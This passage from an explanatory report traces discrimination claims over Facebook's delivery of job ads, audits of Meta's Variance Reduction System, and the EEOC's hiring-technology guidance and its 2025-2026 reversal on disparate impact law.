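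The charge is still useful alongside the experiments because it documents equally lopsided audiences for ads from real employers. Ali et al. and Imana et al. controlled the audience but used their own ads. Meta has the audience data for every job ad and a record of the targeting each employer selected, and the EEOC could demand both in an investigation.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

Meta did not answer the allegations in detail. It called fairness in ads "an industry-wide challenge" and said it was working with civil rights groups, academics and regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Facebook Accused by Female Truckers of Skewing Job Ads* (2022). Marketplace's *Female truckers say Facebook's algorithms may be steering job ads away* (2022) reported that Meta also said it was reviewing the complaint and preparing a new system to prevent discrimination.

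The new system came out of a housing case. In June 2022 the federal government sued Meta over discrimination in housing ads, and the two sides settled within days. The Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)* summarizes the terms. Meta agreed to build the Variance Reduction System for housing ads and said it would also use it for job and credit ads.

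While an ad runs, the system compares the people who have seen it with the people eligible to see it, then raises or lowers Meta's bids to make the two audiences more alike. It measures the gap as variance, which is roughly the share of views that would have to move from one group to another for the audiences to match. If men are half of the eligible audience but receive 40% of the views, the variance is 10%. For the North Carolina truck ad, the variance would be about 49% if the eligible audience resembled job hunters, or 36% if it resembled users interested in trucks.

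The settlement required Meta to bring variance by sex to 10% or less for 91.7% of housing ads with at least 1,000 views. The target for race, which Meta estimates from surnames and zip codes, was 81% of those ads. The system does not measure age, so it does not directly address the half of the charge about older workers.

In *Comments on EEOC's Draft Strategic Enforcement Plan* (2023), Upturn's Ebadolahi, Duarte and Janardan objected to Meta's system and asked the EEOC to investigate ad delivery without waiting for complaints. The system applies only to ads labeled as housing, employment or credit. Advertisers label their own ads, the field was not mandatory, and Meta's software for catching unlabeled ads had missed some of the ads in the charge. The system also compares an ad's actual audience with its eligible audience, so if an employer selects a mostly male audience, a mostly male delivery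 counts as a success. Meta had published no targets for job ads, so outsiders could not judge whether the system worked for those ads. Ebadolahi and colleagues wanted Meta to publish the eligible and actual audiences of each ad and to make every advertiser choose a category.

Imana, Shen and colleagues later tested the system by running identical ads with and without it. They switched it on by labeling ads for other things, such as college courses and golf, as housing ads. Variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system and fell below 10% in all of them with it.

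The employment label had much less effect than the housing label. The researchers ran an ad for a hair product that they expected Facebook to show mainly to Black women. Black users accounted for 60–65% of views without the system and 43–44% when the ad carried the housing label. With the employment or credit label, their share was 55–60%, and variance stayed above 10%. This supports Upturn's concern about the missing targets, since Meta seems to have applied the system more weakly where no settlement required results. But the ad was not for a job, and the test measured only race, so it does not show how the system changes the number of women who see a trucking ad.

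Even low variance does not guarantee that more women hear about a job. The system counts views rather than people, so an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero by gender. Across all tests with the housing label, the system reduced the number of people an ad reached by about 10% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. Imana and colleagues generally reached more people in every group for the same money by splitting an ad's budget equally among groups and running a separate campaign for each. Meta could do this on employers' behalf.

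### Rulings in Europe and the charge's status

Regulators in two European countries have since ruled on how Facebook delivers job ads. The evidence came from Global Witness, a nonprofit that ran ads in six countries, including the Netherlands and France. Facebook showed ads for mechanics mainly to men and ads for preschool teachers mainly to women, Egypt Independent reported.

In February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights ruled that Meta's algorithm indirectly discriminated by gender. According to Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, the institute treated showing job ads as a service under Dutch equal treatment law, so nobody had to prove that Meta was an employment agency. The ruling is not binding, but a court would have to consider it, KVIA reported. France's rights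 watchdog, the Défenseur des droits, also found indirect sex discrimination in October 2025. Meta rejected that ruling, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025).

Lawyers from AARP Foundation, the charitable affiliate of the older Americans' organization AARP, joined the Real Women in Trucking charge in December 2023, while it was pending at the EEOC (AARP Foundation, 2023). As of December 2026, no outcome is public. Title VII forbids the EEOC to make charges public, so the agency could have investigated or closed this one without announcing it.

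## What the EEOC was asked to do and what it did

The charge against Meta depended on workers and lawyers willing to bring it. For nearly three years before they filed it, Upturn had been asking the EEOC to look for discrimination on its own initiative.

### Letters and a reply, 2020 and 2021

In February 2020 a House subcommittee held a hearing on technology and workers' civil rights. Upturn and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights jointly submitted *The Future of Work*, by Rieke, Duarte and Janardan. It called for notices and explanations for applicants, and public third-party audits of vendors and employers. It also called for the EEOC to have the means for "proactive oversight" instead of relying on applicants to complain.

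Ten Democratic senators, led by Michael Bennet, wrote to the EEOC on December 8, 2020, citing "Help Wanted" three times. They asked whether the agency had ever investigated hiring technology, whether it could study such technology without a charge of discrimination, and whether it could obtain algorithms and applicant data to test for disparate impact.

The EEOC (2021) replied in January that it knew of no charges or enforcement actions over hiring technology, and it described several obstacles to studying the technology. Employers would probably not share data voluntarily, since the agency might later use it against them. The EEOC could not compel them to, because courts enforce its subpoenas only when it has a plausible basis for jurisdiction over a charge. Vendors might claim trade secrecy. Finally, citing "Help Wanted" for its account of Pymetrics, the EEOC said that such a tool compares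 applicants with each employer's own staff, so a finding about one employer might not apply to another.

The point about differences between employers is partly right, since Bommasani and colleagues later found adverse impact in only a minority of Pymetrics positions. But they found this by studying one vendor's models across many employers, a design that a federal study could also have used. The subpoena problem is more serious, although a Commissioner charge would avoid it.

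Yu and colleagues proposed ways around both obstacles in the memo that Upturn and its allies sent on July 13, 2021 to Burrows, the new EEOC chair, and to three officials at the Labor and Justice Departments. Their main requests were to:

- study which hiring technologies employers use and what effects they have, with the cooperation of large employers or vendors where appropriate;
- consider Commissioner charges and directed investigations when that research supported them;
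- revise the Uniform Guidelines to cover recruitment and disability and to put more weight on whether a test relates to the job, and meanwhile publish informal guidance on testing and auditing software;
- treat everyone whom hiring software screens as an applicant for record-keeping purposes, even people who never formally applied, and keep records of accommodations for disabled applicants;
- hold public workshops and share what the agencies learned.

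### The 2021 initiative and Upturn's influence

On October 28, 2021, Burrows announced an initiative on AI and algorithmic fairness. The EEOC said it planned to set up an internal working group, hold listening sessions, gather information about hiring technologies, identify promising practices and issue technical assistance.

The EEOC wanted information about the "adoption, design, and impact of hiring and other employment-related technologies." Fifteen weeks earlier, Yu and colleagues had asked agencies to collect information about the "adoption, design, and impact of hiring technologies." Upturn had sent their memo to Burrows, and the wording is so similar that someone who drafted the EEOC's announcement had probably read it.

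This is much weaker evidence that the memo caused the initiative. The senators had already asked about the "development and design, use, and impacts" of hiring technologies, and the National Law Review said the agency was probably responding to them. The EEOC had held a meeting on big data in 2016 and trained its systemic investigators on AI during 2021. Keith Sonderling, one of its Republican commissioners, talked publicly about using Commissioner charges against biased hiring software. The Center for Democracy & Technology, which signed Upturn's memo, had published its own study of hiring tools and disability in December 2020, which the EEOC had also cited.

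However, the senators relied on "Help Wanted" to explain hiring technologies and how they could reproduce discrimination. Some of the pressure on the EEOC that seems independent of Upturn therefore came from its research. The evidence is consistent with Upturn supplying facts and wording to a movement that had several other sources of support. It does not show that the EEOC would have done nothing without Upturn.

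The EEOC also chose the less demanding requests. It promised meetings, information and guidance, but did not promise Commissioner charges, revised Guidelines or new record-keeping rules.

The Labor Department went further than the EEOC in asking employers about their selection tools. Its Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs audits federal contractors, and Yu and colleagues had complained that the office did not ask contractors which tools they used. By January 2024, the office had added a question about automated tools to the letter that opens an audit. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that authorized the office's audits for race and sex discrimination.

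### The guidance of 2022 and 2023

In May 2022 the EEOC published technical assistance on the Americans with Disabilities Act. It warned that tools that score personality or speech patterns could unlawfully screen out disabled people who can do the job, with a reasonable accommodation if they need one. It encouraged employers to tell applicants what a tool measures and how to request an accommodation.

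A year later, the EEOC addressed Title VII in *Assessing Adverse Impact in Software, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It treated software as a selection procedure whenever an employer uses it to make or inform decisions about hiring, promotion or dismissal. The word "inform" matters because many vendors had defended their products by pointing out that people make the final decision. The EEOC's examples included résumé scanners, chatbots that reject candidates who lack set requirements, video software that evaluates facial expressions and speech, and games that produce a "job fit" score. Byte Back noted in *EEOC Issues Guidance on Assessing AI Employment Tools Under Title VII* (2023) that the EEOC's definitions were broad enough to cover software that tracks employees' keystrokes.

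An employer can be liable for a tool that a vendor designed or operates. The EEOC suggested that employers ask the vendor whether it had checked for lower selection rates among protected groups. But an employer could still be liable if the vendor's answer was wrong and the tool had an unlawful disparate impact.

The EEOC called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb." It repeated the Guidelines' caution that smaller gaps in selection rates may still count as adverse impact, and added that courts do not always accept the rule in place of a test of statistical significance. It therefore advised employers to ask vendors which of these two standards they had used. A vendor that adjusted its model to reach a ratio of 0.80 could not assume that its customers were legally safe.

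The EEOC did more than restate the Guidelines on less discriminatory alternatives. It noted that developing an algorithm can produce several versions that work about equally well, and warned that an employer could be liable for failing to adopt a less discriminatory version considered during development. An EEOC investigator could ask to see those versions. The agency also told employers that they could generally change a tool during development if they found it would have an adverse impact.

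The document had no legal force, and it left out two of Upturn's main concerns. The EEOC expressly declined to address whether a tool validly measures job-related traits. The document explained how employers could detect an unequal result, but not whether a correlation with past performance would justify it. The EEOC mentioned recruitment among the uses of algorithms but gave no advice about ad delivery.

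### The last requests and two court cases

The EEOC settled its first case over automated hiring in 2023. iTutorGroup, which hired online English tutors, agreed to pay $365,000 over allegations that its software rejected women over 55 and men over 60. A fixed age limit is disparate treatment, so the case did not test how the agency would handle a model that learns its own criteria.

On January 25, 2024, six organizations, including Upturn and the American Civil Liberties Union, wrote to Burrows again. In Upturn's *EEOC priorities on automated systems and technological discrimination*, they welcomed the guidance, the public hearings and a new enforcement plan that named targeted job ads as a possible source of discrimination. They also repeated several requests from 2021, including for technical studies, Commissioner charges and records on people whom software screens before they apply. Charges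 are confidential, so the EEOC could have opened some without the coalition's knowledge, but a technical study would probably have been public.

They also wanted the full Commission to vote on formal guidance, which they thought courts would be more likely to follow. The guidance would explain how often employers should retest a tool for adverse impact and validity, and how to judge whether a less discriminatory alternative works as well. They asked the EEOC to state that targeted advertising counts as a screening method when an employer relies on it to find all its applicants or to limit their number. They also wanted to know when vendors and ad platforms would themselves be liable.

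Less than three months later, the EEOC took a position on vendors' liability in a brief supporting Derek Mobley, who alleges that Workday's screening software discriminated against him because of his race, age and disability. The EEOC argued that Workday could be liable as an employment agency, an indirect employer or an agent of the employers that use its software. In July 2024 the court rejected the employment agency theory but allowed Mobley's main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent.

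### The reversal of 2025 and 2026

President Trump returned to office in January 2025 and made Andrea Lucas the EEOC's acting chair. That month the agency removed its AI guidance from its website. The guidance had needed only a chair's approval, so a new chair could withdraw it without a vote. Withdrawing the formal guidance that the coalition had requested would have required a vote, which would have delayed the reversal but not prevented it. Trump also dismissed Burrows and another Democratic commissioner, which left the EEOC with too few members to vote on policy until October 2025.

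In April 2025 Trump ordered the EEOC and other agencies to deprioritize disparate impact enforcement, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies* (2026). In the order, Executive Order 14281, he objected that the doctrine creates a "near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever groups have different outcomes.

The EEOC applied this policy to its investigations in September 2025, when it told its offices to close charges based only on disparate impact. The law firm Jackson Lewis described the change as a halt to disparate impact investigations. The instruction did not cover charges of intentional discrimination, so its terms did not require the EEOC to close the charge against Meta, which alleges both disparate impact and intentional discrimination.

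Lucas then asked the Justice Department whether the EEOC's approach to disparate impact was constitutional. The Office of Legal Counsel answered on June 9, 2026 that it was not.

### The constitutional argument

The Office of Legal Counsel reasoned that if unequal results alone can make an employer liable, employers will avoid lawsuits by making decisions according to race. It argued that because the government may not discriminate by race itself, it may not pressure employers to do so. Its main example was the 2009 Supreme Court case *Ricci v. DeStefano*. New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters did better than others and the city feared a disparate impact suit. The Court found the city liable for disparate treatment instead.

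To avoid striking down the statute, the office read disparate impact as a way to detect practices that are likely to be intentionally discriminatory. It had to reconcile this reading with *Griggs*, where the lower courts had found no such intent. It argued that intent was at least a serious possibility there, because Duke Power had segregated its jobs by race and introduced a test on the day Title VII took effect.

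This reading would make hiring software much easier to defend. "Help Wanted" describes an employer whose model favored people living near work because they stayed in their jobs longer. If the model rejected too many Black applicants, the Uniform Guidelines would require a validation study. According to the opinion, the employer only has to show that the model is a reasonable way to reduce turnover, because selection procedures are "presumptively job-related." The applicant must prove that the model caused the racial gap and identify an alternative that would reduce turnover equally well. If the cost or effectiveness of that alternative is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

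The office also condemned the Guidelines' rules on validation. It counted 34 "essential" documentation requirements for a criterion-related study, 25 for a construct study and 19 for a content study, and argued that they went far beyond what Title VII requires. Upturn had criticized the same rules as too easy to satisfy.

The disagreement extends to fixing a biased model. In 2023 the EEOC had encouraged employers to check their tools and change them if necessary. The Office of Legal Counsel argued that even a neutral-looking change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. An employer that retrains a model because it selects too few Black applicants could now face a claim from white applicants whom the new version rejects. The majority in *Ricci* had been more permissive about changes made before a test is given, allowing employers to consider how to design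 it to give people of all races a fair opportunity.

The Justice Department said the opinion would let businesses "hire based on performance." Burrows answered that the law already lets them, because it forbids only unjustified disparate impact and protects people of every race equally. She argued that having to justify a selection tool gives employers a reason to check whether it predicts performance. Without that requirement, she said, AI could reject large numbers of capable people for reasons nobody can explain.

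On July 1 Burrows and other former EEOC leaders published a longer rebuttal, which Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) summarizes. They noted that since 1964 Title VII has prohibited practices that "deprive or tend to deprive" people of job opportunities, wording that does not depend on motive. They also objected that the opinion relied heavily on a concurrence in *Ricci* that only Justice Antonin Scalia joined, and on a 2026 voting rights case about deliberate racial redistricting.

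The former leaders have the better argument about the text, because the 1991 law requires the employer to "demonstrate" that a practice is job related, which is hard to reconcile with presuming that it is. The constitutional question is more open. The majority in *Ricci* declined to decide whether fear of disparate impact liability could ever justify race-conscious action under the Constitution, and the Supreme Court warned in a 2015 housing case that liability based only on statistics would raise serious constitutional questions. But Title VII does not impose liability based on statistics alone, since the employer can defend the practice.

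### Further rescissions and the remaining legal routes

On June 30, 2026, the EEOC also rescinded two older policy documents on voluntary affirmative action. In July, ABC News reported that the administration was seeking to end the annual reports in which tens of thousands of employers give the demographic makeup of their workforces. Yu and colleagues had wanted to add disability to those reports.

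In October the EEOC sent a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Upturn had asked for stricter Guidelines. This step did not repeal the Guidelines, but final rescission would remove the federal standard for testing hiring tools. Later that month the EEOC revoked its guidance on applicants' arrest and conviction records, according to Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*. That guidance had also relied on disparate impact.

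None of these steps changed Title VII. Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* explains that the June opinion binds only the EEOC and is not a court ruling. Workers can still file a charge, get a notice of their right to sue and bring a disparate impact case in federal court. The EEOC can still pursue intentional discrimination, such as an age limit written into software.

State law is another route. The opinion does not affect state disparate impact claims, according to the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). An Illinois law that took effect in January 2026, for example, prohibits employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect.

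The Office of Legal Counsel also left age discrimination aside, because the Constitution does not treat age classifications as strictly as racial ones. In May 2025 the court in Mobley's case allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join his age claim against Workday. Such claims are still uncertain, because courts disagree about whether job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate impact claims based on age.

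Claims against ad platforms are less likely to succeed. The charge against Meta relies mainly on the employment agency theory that the court rejected for Workday, although the theory is stronger against Meta because Facebook helps find applicants. Private plaintiffs also have less access to evidence than the EEOC, because they usually have to persuade a court that their claim is plausible before the company must hand over selection rates or audience data.
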